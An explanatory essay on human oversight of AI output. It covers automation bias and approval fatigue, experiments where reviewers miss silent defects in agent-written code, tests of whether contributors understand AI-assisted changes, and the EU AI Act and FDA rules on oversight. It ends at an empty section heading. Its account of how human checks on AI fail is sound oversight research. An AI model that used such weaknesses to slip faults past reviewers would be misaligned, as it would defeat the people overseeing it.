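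*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that organisations rotate the people who oversee agents and train them to recognise signs of fatigue. It is a position paper and does not test the idea on reviewers. Rotation makes sense if a reviewer's attention fades after 20 or 30 minutes, but it can't do much about what people have learned over months. The open-source reviewers whom Yu and colleagues followed wrote fewer comments as the year went on, even though they had plenty of breaks between reviews. Rotation also needs several people who know the code, and many teams have only one or two for a difficult part of the system. The 1993 experiment suggests that an easier change would be to give reviewers a stretch of time with nothing else to do.

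### Searching for things that are rarely there

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, even when no machine is helping them. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues had people search artificial images of baggage for forbidden objects. When the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%, the share of those objects that people missed rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that also found the effect in trained radiologists and airport security staff.

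Reviewing code is more like searching a medical image than watching a gauge. A gauge may return to normal before anyone looks, but a radiologist can study an image for as long as necessary, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. A reviewer can do the same with a code change. But radiologists who screen for breast cancer in North America can expect only three or four cancers in every 1,000 women, and someone who keeps finding nothing may stop looking too soon.

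Researchers disagree about why this happens. An early explanation was that searchers who rarely find a target become more willing to say there isn't one. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* argues instead that searchers' minds wander more often when targets are rare. Both could be true of code review, where an attentive reviewer might look straight at an odd line and assume it is all right, and a tired one might skim the change.

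Planting targets to make them less rare has had mixed results. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the search task, including adding a second searcher and forcing people to answer more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one change raised the detection of rare targets. It inserted short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. People detected more of the rare targets, but they also reported more targets that weren't there. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials, which are images with a known answer, did not make screening more sensitive than having two people screen each image.

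A software team could plant faults in some changes and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they had missed. The team would have to make the faults realistic and make sure it removed them all before merging. If reviewers responded as Wolfe's searchers did, they would also delay more changes that were sound, and authors would have to spend time defending them. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made all the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. A team might avoid this loss of trust by telling reviewers that colleagues plant some of the faults, so that they don't blame the AI for them.

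Rewards can also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward than common ones. Rarity still had a stronger effect than reward. Few companies reward reviewers for finding faults, and a manager who counts merged changes rewards them for approving work instead.

### Evidence from people checking AI

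The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of research on AI risks, cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 online workers as evidence that automation bias persists. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed each worker ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was right. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves so they could control where the errors came and what kind they were.

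Some workers only had to mark a wrong figure as wrong, while others also had to supply the right one. Those who had to supply it accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The extra effort made people more willing to accept figures, which is dangerous mainly when a missed error does more harm than a false alarm. Code reviewers face a similar imbalance, since they can approve a change with one click but must write an explanation to reject it.

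Other results from the experiment fit the theory less well. People checked the last seven suggestions equally well whether the first three had been correct or wrong, though three may be too few to build a habit. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers also made no difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence or because people were already doing their best. Workers with more favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors, but fewer than half of all workers completed the attitude survey, and the researchers could not assign attitudes at random.

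Results from online workers may also exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias had experts doing tasks suited to their work, and the studies that did find bias among experts doing such tasks found much less of it. Experts with something at stake are probably less prone to automation bias than the experiments on online workers suggest, although Parasuraman and Manzey's review gives no reason to think they are immune.

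Doctors are an important test because they have expertise and a stake in the outcome. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians assessed three patient cases without AI and then six with predictions from an AI model, some of them wrong. For a randomly chosen half of the clinicians, the model sometimes withheld its prediction and left the decision to them. Withholding predictions reduced the overall harm from automation bias, but clinicians more often missed a condition that was there. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, much as Skitka's students overlooked events that the aid did not flag.

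Another remedy is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had participants in pathology make an estimate from an image, then a second one with the AI's estimate in view. The researchers counted how often someone who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after wrong advice. Committing first makes this harm measurable, but it does not stop people from changing their minds. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that "cognitive forcing", a family of techniques that make people think before or while they receive advice, can reduce overreliance. *Confirmation bias* (2025) used a lighter version, in which participants only had to say which of two answers they leaned towards, or neither, before seeing the AI's.

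Committing to an answer first is harder in code review, because there is no single number to estimate and writing one's own version would mean doing the work the agent was meant to save. But a reviewer could read the problem description and list the cases most likely to go wrong before opening the agent's code. An experiment suggests this would help, because the programmers in it struggled mainly with knowing what to check.

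Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the supplied tests in two others. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect that the tests did not catch. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. For 34 of the 43 they did not fix, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five.

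In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond running the required tests. In 23 of those, they made only a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent whether its code was right. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Entering a charge and an equal refund, which should have come to zero, could expose the defect, but rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal it. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they did not realise what it meant.

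People who knew more Python fixed more of the silent defects. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% and the six beginners fixed 17%, though these groups are small. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference, so programming skill seems to have mattered more than practice at delegating to AI.

A visible failure made participants more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people faced that second sequence, so the difference may be much smaller than it looks. If it is real, a team would have to plant faults often to keep reviewers alert. After the first three tasks, participants received feedback showing which of their solutions had failed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks became better targeted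 but no more frequent. Some of the gain may have come from practice, or from realising that the tasks contained traps.

The agent in this experiment was wrong at first in four of the six tasks, so the result shows that passing tests can reassure people even when faults are common. It does not measure how people treat an AI that is usually right. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before the experiment described the effect of success more directly: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

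Agents also ask for permission before actions such as running a command or deleting a file. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users face so many of these requests that they stop paying close attention to them. A high approval rate doesn't prove that this is happening. If 98 of every 100 requests are harmless, a user who reads them all carefully will approve 98, only two fewer than a user who approves everything without reading. To tell these users apart, a company has to check whether they approved the two harmful requests.

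### How a more accurate AI can leave more errors

The number of errors that get past review depends on how much work arrives and how often it is wrong, as well as on how closely people check. It equals

N · p · (1 − d)

where N is the number of changes, p is the share that are faulty, and d is the share of faulty changes that reviewers catch. The figures in this table are invented:

| Case | Changes | Faulty | Caught | Faults that escape |
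|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI | 100 | 10% | 70% | 3 |
| Better AI, same volume, weaker checking | 100 | 2% | 40% | 1.2 |
| Better AI, ten times the volume, same checking | 1,000 | 2% | 70% | 6 |
| Better AI, ten times the volume, weaker checking | 1,000 | 2% | 40% | 12 |

The better AI makes a fifth as many errors per change, but four times as many get past review in total. With ten times the volume, 6 faults would get through even if people checked as well as before, which is twice the original number. Weaker checking doubles that to 12. If the volume had stayed at 100 changes, only two would have been faulty, so the better AI would have left fewer faults even with no review. Complacency is therefore no reason to prefer a less accurate AI for the same amount of work. Skitka's students did the same 100 tasks with or without the aid, and they made fewer errors with it.

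Hidden faults can increase even if volume grows less than tenfold. The company that He and colleagues studied came to produce 3.1 times as many pull requests in little over a year. With that increase, 310 changes with 2% faulty and 40% of the faults caught would leave 3.7 undetected faults, slightly more than the original three. Whether this matters depends on what the faults do, but the formula counts a misspelt label and a leak of customer data equally. Each change is also less likely to carry an undetected fault, with 1.2% doing so in the last row of the table compared with 3% in the first. That benefits a user who relies on one change, but a team that has to keep the whole system running has more hidden faults to deal with.

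Reviewers would have to catch 85% of the faulty changes to get back to three escaped faults per 1,000 changes, a higher rate than they achieved when faults were common. Planting faulty changes might recover part of the loss. The team would need to plant about 89 to bring the share of faulty changes reviewers see back to a tenth. If that restored detection to 70%, 6 real faults would escape instead of 12, and reviewers would have 9% more changes to read, not counting time spent on false alarms.

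People can also catch a smaller share of errors without becoming less attentive, because the errors themselves change. Beck and colleagues found that workers caught 82% of simple errors, such as two confused digits, but 31% of those they could recognise only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. At those rates, if four-fifths of an AI's errors were simple, people would catch 72% of all its errors. If a later version removed most of the simple errors, so that they made up only a fifth of the total, people checking just as carefully would catch 41%. Rotation and planted faults can help reviewers who would recognise an error if they looked properly, but even a fully alert reviewer can approve an error if they don't understand the rule the AI has broken.

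## Does being able to explain a change show that someone understands it?

A maintainer can't observe understanding directly, so most of the rules use explanation as a test of it. People who don't understand a change can pass by repeating what an AI told them, or because the question was too easy. The test can also fail someone who understands the change but explains it badly, perhaps because they are writing in a second language.

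Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 people submit changes and half of them understand their own. If the project asks for a written explanation, 45 of the 50 who understand their change pass, but so do 40 of the 50 who don't, because an AI can write the answer. Of the 85 who pass, 47% don't understand their change, so the test is hardly better than accepting everyone. If reviewers ask questions live instead, 40 of those who understand and 10 of those who don't might pass. Only a fifth of those who pass would then not understand their change, but the project would turn away 10 people who do understand theirs instead of 5. Researchers have measured parts of the problem, mostly in small experiments and often with students.

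### Thinking that one understands

The easiest test is to ask contributors whether they understand their change, but people often overestimate how well they understand things. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out step by step how some of the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. They suggested that people mistake seeing a device's parts for knowing how the parts work together. A programmer looking at tidy code with well-chosen names could easily make the same mistake.

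Trying to explain the code can therefore show contributors what they have missed, even if no reviewer reads the explanation. Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, tested a rule of this kind on 78 students and recent graduates of coding courses, all new to React, a toolkit for building web interfaces. One group worked without AI, one used it freely, and one had to explain AI-written code in their own words before adding it to the program. A second AI model marked the explanations from one to five. It passed explanations of why the code worked and rejected those that only described what it did. People whose explanations failed received guiding questions and tried again.

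The two groups with AI did equally well at building the program. Everyone then had 30 minutes to do maintenance work without AI. Of those who had used AI freely, 77% failed, compared with 39% of those who had to explain the code. Having to explain it evidently helped, but many in that group still failed even though they could add AI-written code only after passing the explanation test. The 39% figure probably overstates how often people passed the test without understanding the code, since beginners can understand code and still lack the skill to repair it.

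### When the AI supplies the answers

Zig's reviewers could tell from mistakes in the replies that some contributors were relaying an AI model's answers, and better models will make fewer such mistakes. A rule like Ghostty's against AI help with explanations is also hard to enforce, because a maintainer who sees only a written reply can't tell whether the contributor or a model wrote it.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran into this problem in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* while preparing an experiment with a group that was not supposed to use AI. In the first trial run, 35% of that group used it anyway. The researchers gave stricter warnings in the second trial run, but about 25% still used it, for the quiz as well as the programming. They detected this because the programming platform recorded copying and pasting. They then switched to a recruitment service that allowed screen recording, and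 confirmed from the recordings that people followed the rule.

These were paid online workers, and open-source contributors may be more honest or have more reason to cheat. But maintainers have much less evidence than the researchers had. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) expected people to break a ban, so they gave their comparison group a chatbot that provided only short, general examples of code. Five people in that group tried to get it to do more.

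Supervision in person seems to work better. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website that doesn't enforce any limit on AI. The study matched them to the entry lists of two competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The results were consistent with those competitions selecting people who had built their own skill. An employer could question a change's author face to face, but few open-source projects could do this with contributors around the world.

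### What reviewers accept as evidence

Many reviewers already distrust polished text. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. Of the respondents, 65% were more likely to postpone or skip an AI-authored pull request if it had a vague or generic AI-written description. If they suspected that a newcomer had submitted AI work with little care, 56% wanted the newcomer to demonstrate understanding before they reviewed it.

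Respondents also rated ten signs that a newcomer's AI-assisted work was credible. These are the shares who called each of six signs highly or extremely influential:

| Sign | Share |
|---|---|
| Responds professionally to first feedback | 82% |
| Gives evidence of testing beyond "it works for me" | 81% |
| Keeps the change to a suitable scope | 78% |
| Responds to failed automated checks | 72% |
| Has an active GitHub profile | 23% |
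| Says they intend to keep contributing | 21% |

Reviewers wanted more explanation for some changes than for others. If a change was meant to reorganise code without altering its behaviour, and the automated tests passed, 52% would probably accept it from a human author without further explanation, but only 20% would if an AI had written it. The survey's wording and question order may have exaggerated this difference. Still, it makes sense that reviewers would want more explanation for this kind of change, because ordinary tests can't show that all of the code's behaviour is unchanged. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), which also draws on a survey of 239 practitioners, reports that practitioners gave more weight to independent reasoning than to tests or explanations before approving AI-authored changes.

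The surveys show what reviewers trust, but not whether the people who pass understand their changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* argues that it is hard to respond well to feedback without understanding the change. This is true of someone working without an agent, but a contributor can give each comment to an agent and send back its revision. The agent can also run more tests and fix failed checks. Researchers have to test people directly to find out what they understand.

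### Finding faults in written, generated and unseen code

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested understanding by asking people to find faults. They recruited 38 people, from undergraduates to professional developers, and analysed the results of the 35 who finished. The three small tasks, in the programming language Java, were to remove the last line break from a piece of text, turn percentages into grades and calculate invoices. Each needed only a single method, a block of code that does one job.

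Each participant wrote one solution without AI, produced another with an AI chat tool, and only read the description of a third task. The researchers varied which task went with which condition. In this crossover design, everyone went through every condition, so the researchers could compare each participant's results across conditions.

The participants didn't know the study was about comprehension, so they had no special reason to study their code. Their solutions had to pass the researchers' tests. The experimenter then put four faults into each solution, such as a reversed condition or a number that was off by one. The experimenter also put five faults into a ready-made solution to the task the participant had only read about. Participants had to find the faults without running the code or using other help.

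| | Code they wrote | Code they generated | Code they had never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per fault found, adjusted | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |

On average, participants were 20% faster and found 11% more faults with code they had written than with code they had generated. They did much better with generated code than with code they hadn't seen before, so they must have learned something from writing prompts and checking the results. Writing the code was associated with 22% less time per fault than generating it, and each additional point on a five-point rating of a participant's coding skill was associated with 37% less.

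The AI tool cut average programming time from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds, and participants spent only half a minute longer searching for faults. But they missed more faults, and dealing with one missed fault in a real system could take far more than the roughly ten minutes saved.

Part of the difference came from memory. Participants said they found 59% of the faults in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the generated code. They searched for the faults in the same session, so the gap might be different weeks later, when they had forgotten the details.

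Participants had some idea of how well they understood the code. Of the 33 with usable ratings, 12 said they understood their own code better than the generated code, 18 rated both the same and three said the opposite. Each additional point of self-rated understanding went with about 20% less time per fault. Participants may still have had an illusion of explanatory depth, because people can know which code they understand better and still overestimate how well they understand all of it. The median rating for generated code was five out of five, yet participants missed a fifth of the faults in it.

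Oertel and colleagues also measured how much of the final code came from the AI and how much of the task description people had copied into their prompts. They treated copying as a sign of low engagement. People who relied heavily on the AI and copied much of the task description were significantly slower to find faults. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and weaker programmers may have copied more.

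The tasks were much smaller than most real changes. Three participants who saw little or no difference in their understanding expected to see one in larger tasks. The AI was a small model, Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode turned off. It failed the grading task in all ten of the researchers' first attempts when they gave it only the description, so participants often had to correct it. Doing so may have helped them understand the code better than if an agent had got it right first time. But Oertel and colleagues point out that a stronger model might write code closer to what developers expect. The sample consisted of students, academics and developers whom the researchers could easily reach, so the exact percentages may not apply to professional teams.

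### Why other experiments gave different results

Shen and Tamkin found a clearer loss of understanding in their main experiment, a randomised trial with 52 people who regularly programmed in Python. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a Python library new to them, and half could use an AI chat assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and those who had been given the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. They weren't reliably faster at the tasks either. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

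*Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) found no reliable difference in students' comprehension with and without AI. Fifteen graduate students added features to a web application of 3,818 lines, first without AI and then with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. With Copilot they passed 7.2 of 13 tests on average, up from 4.2, but their comprehension scores were 48%, compared with 52% without it. The students already knew the application by the time they used Copilot, which could have hidden a drop in comprehension. With only 15 people, the study could also have missed a moderate drop.

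The students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment did worse on some questions and equally well on others. The 54 students built a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their code, and the others used the limited chatbot and had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards they answered 12 questions about their own programs:

| Question | Agent users correct | Chatbot users correct |
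|---|---|---|
| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this code changed? | 74% | 75% |

The agent users were barely better than chance at recognising their code, yet they predicted the effect of a change as well as people who had written their own. The prediction questions showed the relevant code, so students could work out the answer on the spot. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how their website behaves.

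The experiments therefore disagree partly because they tested different things. Shen and Tamkin tested whether people had learned a new library, which takes practice. Qiao and colleagues asked students about an existing application that none of them had written. Balepur and colleagues required students to remember code as well as reason about it. Reviewers seldom need an author to remember the exact code, but they need someone who can say what will happen if it changes. A recall test would fail some people who can predict the effects of a change.

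### Delegating without disengaging

People who delegate the writing of code often stop trying to work out what the code does, though they can still study the result.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of how people used the assistant. Four people had it write all the code and pasted in the result. They took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39% on the quiz. Two others had it write the code, then asked it how the code worked. They took 24 minutes and scored 86%. Another four kept asking the assistant to find and fix errors. They took 31 minutes and scored 24%, so spending more time with the assistant did not in itself lead to more understanding. These groups are too small for the exact scores to mean much.

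Other researchers found similar patterns. In Qiao and colleagues' study, after writing code, students with higher comprehension scores went straight back to look at the code 4.7 times as often as the other students did. Among the agent users in Balepur and colleagues' study, those who approved edits file by file scored 78% on comprehension, compared with 62% for those who let edits through automatically. But the file-by-file group also knew more about web development at the start, and even they scored below the average for chatbot users.

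In all these cases, people chose how closely to engage, and better programmers may choose to engage more. Sankaranarayanan's experiment is stronger evidence because the experimenter decided who had to explain the code. Both AI groups had the AI write the code, but the group that had to explain it failed the maintenance task about half as often. Some products now encourage closer engagement. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes a learning mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that leaves small but important pieces for the developer to write.

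### Stronger tests and what they cost

Mahmoud (2026), in *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education*, argues that a student's finished code is no longer good evidence of what the student understands. He recommends spoken explanations, tracing what code does, locating faults, and asking for a change some time after the original work. Maintainers could use similar tests. The times below are rough estimates for a reviewer who has already read a change of ordinary size:

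| Test | Reviewer's time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | 2–5 minutes | An AI can write it |
| Predicting what the code will do | 3–5 minutes | The contributor can run the code or ask an AI |
| Short quiz on the change | 5–10 minutes | The contributor can guess or get help |
| Spoken questions on a call | 15–20 minutes | People who are nervous or less fluent may do badly |
| Modifying the code without AI, while the reviewer watches | 25–40 minutes | People may struggle with syntax they usually leave to AI |

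Asking contributors to predict how their code will behave takes little effort and tests something the project needs. A reviewer could ask what a billing program would do with a charge followed by an equal refund, the case that exposed a hidden defect in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Such questions work best on a call, where the contributor has less chance to run the code first and the reviewer can follow up on a vague answer.

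Quizzes take contributors little time. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) describes a quiz with four multiple-choice questions and a limit of two to three minutes, and Qiao and colleagues allowed ten minutes for eight questions. Most of the reviewer's time would go into writing the questions. An AI could do much of this work. Balepur and colleagues used one this way and found few mistakes in the samples they checked. The questions must not give away each other's answers. In one of Shen and Tamkin's trial runs, participants scrolled back and forth between questions to work out the right answers.

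Modifying the code is the test closest to the work a project will later need. Balepur and colleagues gave students 20 minutes for such a task, and Sankaranarayanan gave 30. A reviewer could save time by letting automated tests mark the result, but would still have to watch any contributor who might use AI. The task can also measure the wrong skill. In the last of Shen and Tamkin's trial runs, 40% of the people working without AI failed to finish within 35 minutes, and several of them struggled with basic Python syntax rather than the new library. The researchers added syntax hints for the main experiment, and a reviewer could do the same.

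Success at modifying code also depends on how good the code is. When students in Balepur and colleagues' study extended their games without the agent, those who had used it earlier did about as well as those who hadn't. The earlier users understood their code less well but had started with better code, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Using the slower tests on every change would reduce the number a reviewer could handle. At half an hour per change, a reviewer can get through 12 in a six-hour day. Adding 15 minutes of spoken questions to each review would cut that to eight. Spending 35 minutes watching the contributor modify the work instead would cut it to five or six.

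Questioning contributors about a random tenth of changes would take much less time, leaving enough for about 11 reviews a day. Someone who submitted ten changes without understanding any of them would have a 65% chance of being questioned at least once. Random checks would miss most people who submit a single change and leave, so a project would have to question newcomers about their first change and use random checks only for regular contributors.

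## What happens when a law requires a person to understand AI output?

A maintainer can question a contributor about a single change, but a legislator has to write one rule for thousands of hospitals, banks and government offices. The EU's AI Act and a US rule on medical software push companies to make it possible to understand AI output, without requiring anyone to understand each piece. Whether people then try to understand it depends largely on how much time they have and what their employers reward.

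### Article 14: making oversight possible

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets some of its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Many of these are listed in Annex III, which includes software that ranks job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or helps decide who can receive public benefits. Others are safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices. The company that develops a system and puts it on the market is its provider, and an organisation that uses it, such as a bank or an employer, is its deployer.

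Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people whom a deployer assigns to this job must be able to do five things, illustrated here with an invented system that ranks job applicants:

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults | Know that it handles career changers badly, and notice if it starts to reject them all |
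| 14(4)(b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Keep in mind that people accept its rankings too readily |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret its output correctly | Know that a score of 80 compares applicants and is not an 80% chance of success |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Interview someone it ranked near the bottom |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene or stop it safely | Halt the ranking partway through a recruitment round |

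An overseer could do all five without knowing why the system ranked one applicant 14th and another 40th. Most of the required knowledge concerns the system as a whole, so a person can learn it once and apply it to thousands of outputs. This takes far less work than following Ghostty's rule, which requires contributors to understand all the code in every change. But it also gives less protection against any single error, because an overseer who knows that a system is wrong 5% of the time still doesn't know which outputs are wrong.

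The EU AI Act's wording also leaves room for partial understanding. Providers have to enable overseers to understand a system only "as appropriate and proportionate". The European Commission's 2021 draft would have required that overseers be able to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations, but legislators changed this to "properly understand" the relevant ones.

Article 26 separately requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article places a duty on the individual overseer. If an employee approves everything without looking, the employer, rather than the employee, may have broken the law.

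One clause comes closer to requiring a check on every output. When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by matching faces in camera footage, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. They have to judge whether the match is right, but they don't have to work out how the system found it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

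The EU has also weakened a more general duty, in Article 4, for providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with a duty to support staff in developing that knowledge. Providers and deployers do not have to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Legislators reasoned that strict obligations did not suit every organisation and especially burdened smaller firms.

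### Article 86: explaining a decision afterwards

Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most Annex III systems, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. As Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out, the deployer must give the explanation, and the provider must supply the information the deployer needs to write it.

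A bank might tell a rejected applicant that the credit score was decisive and that two missed payments lowered it most. No one at the bank has to understand the score before rejecting the application. The bank also has to prepare explanations only for applicants who ask. If 2% of 10,000 rejected applicants asked, and each explanation took an hour, the bank would need 200 hours instead of 10,000.

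The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar right under data protection law in February 2025. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the person must receive an explanation they can understand of how the process used their data, and that a complex formula is not adequate. It suggested that showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough. An applicant can use such an explanation to spot a mistake without understanding the model.

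### When the EU duties apply

The European Union's amendment postponed Articles 14 and 26. They will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Legislators cited delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, a date set by Article 113 that lawmakers did not postpone. It may have little effect yet, because it covers only high-risk systems, and most of the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. It is therefore unclear whether someone denied a bank loan today could enforce the right.

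A transitional rule also exempts systems that are on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that first sells a ranking system in November 2027 could keep selling the same model to new customers without meeting Article 14. Companies tend to update AI products often, which should limit this exemption. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

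### The US rule: let the doctor check, or let the regulator check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many kinds of software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software from the definition of a device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation of its four criteria:

1. The software does not process medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart traces.
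2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing the professional's judgement.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

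To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that companies identify the software's inputs and describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient, including any that are missing. If it recommends an antibiotic, for instance, a doctor should be able to see that it used a recent hospital stay and had no record of allergies. The doctor can weigh these medical reasons without following the algorithm's calculations.

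The FDA does not think software for urgent decisions can meet this criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis and urgency makes automation bias worse. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease may avoid regulation, but one that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours remains a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not defined when a decision is time-critical. The FDA's test also covers urgency but not the doctor's workload, and a doctor with eight minutes per appointment may not review the basis of a routine recommendation either.

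Meeting the criterion depends on what the company intends and what information it provides, and the criterion does not require the doctor to review anything. The FDA suggests that only some developers may need to test whether users can carry out the review. The guidance is not binding, so companies can meet the criterion in other ways.

Software that fails a criterion can still reach patients, but it remains a device. The company must meet the requirements for devices, which can include FDA review before sale, unless the FDA has chosen not to enforce them for that kind of software. A company can therefore make its software's recommendations reviewable by doctors or accept regulation of the product. The second option allows complex AI to be used legally even when a doctor cannot follow the basis of its advice.

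The FDA recently relaxed part of its approach and no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A doctor who sees one option may think about it less than a doctor who has to choose from a list. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the FDA issued the revised guidance without seeking public comment, which was unusual for changes of this size.

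AI agents may make it harder for doctors to review output. In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA asks whether agents that act in several steps, use outside tools and leave fewer chances for human review need additional evaluation or oversight, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA document is a discussion paper, open for comment until October 2026, and proposes no change in policy.

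### Green's case against human oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies on how governments should oversee algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some stressed that officials could depart from an algorithm's advice, and some required "meaningful" human involvement.

Green argues that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them, partly because of automation bias. The policies can then legitimise bad systems. An agency that wants to use a faulty or controversial algorithm can appear to answer critics by promising that an official will check the output, even though the algorithm is no better. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can both blame the official.

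The harm this does depends on what the agency would have done without the policy. If it would have abandoned a faulty benefits algorithm, the promise of human checks makes people worse off. But even a distracted official may catch a few errors that would have been missed if the agency had run the algorithm with nobody involved. Green's survey cannot show how often each case occurs. The argument seems strongest for uses so contested that an agency could not adopt them without promising oversight.

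Green would instead make agencies justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would review both before the agency could go ahead. An agency could gather some of that evidence by giving officials cases with known errors and counting how many they catch. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) similarly propose that policymakers regulate the person and the machine as one system instead of "carelessly placing a human in the loop". US policymakers have been slow to take this advice. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes human review as fast becoming the default safeguard for government AI, in both the White House's policy framework and new state bills.

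### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

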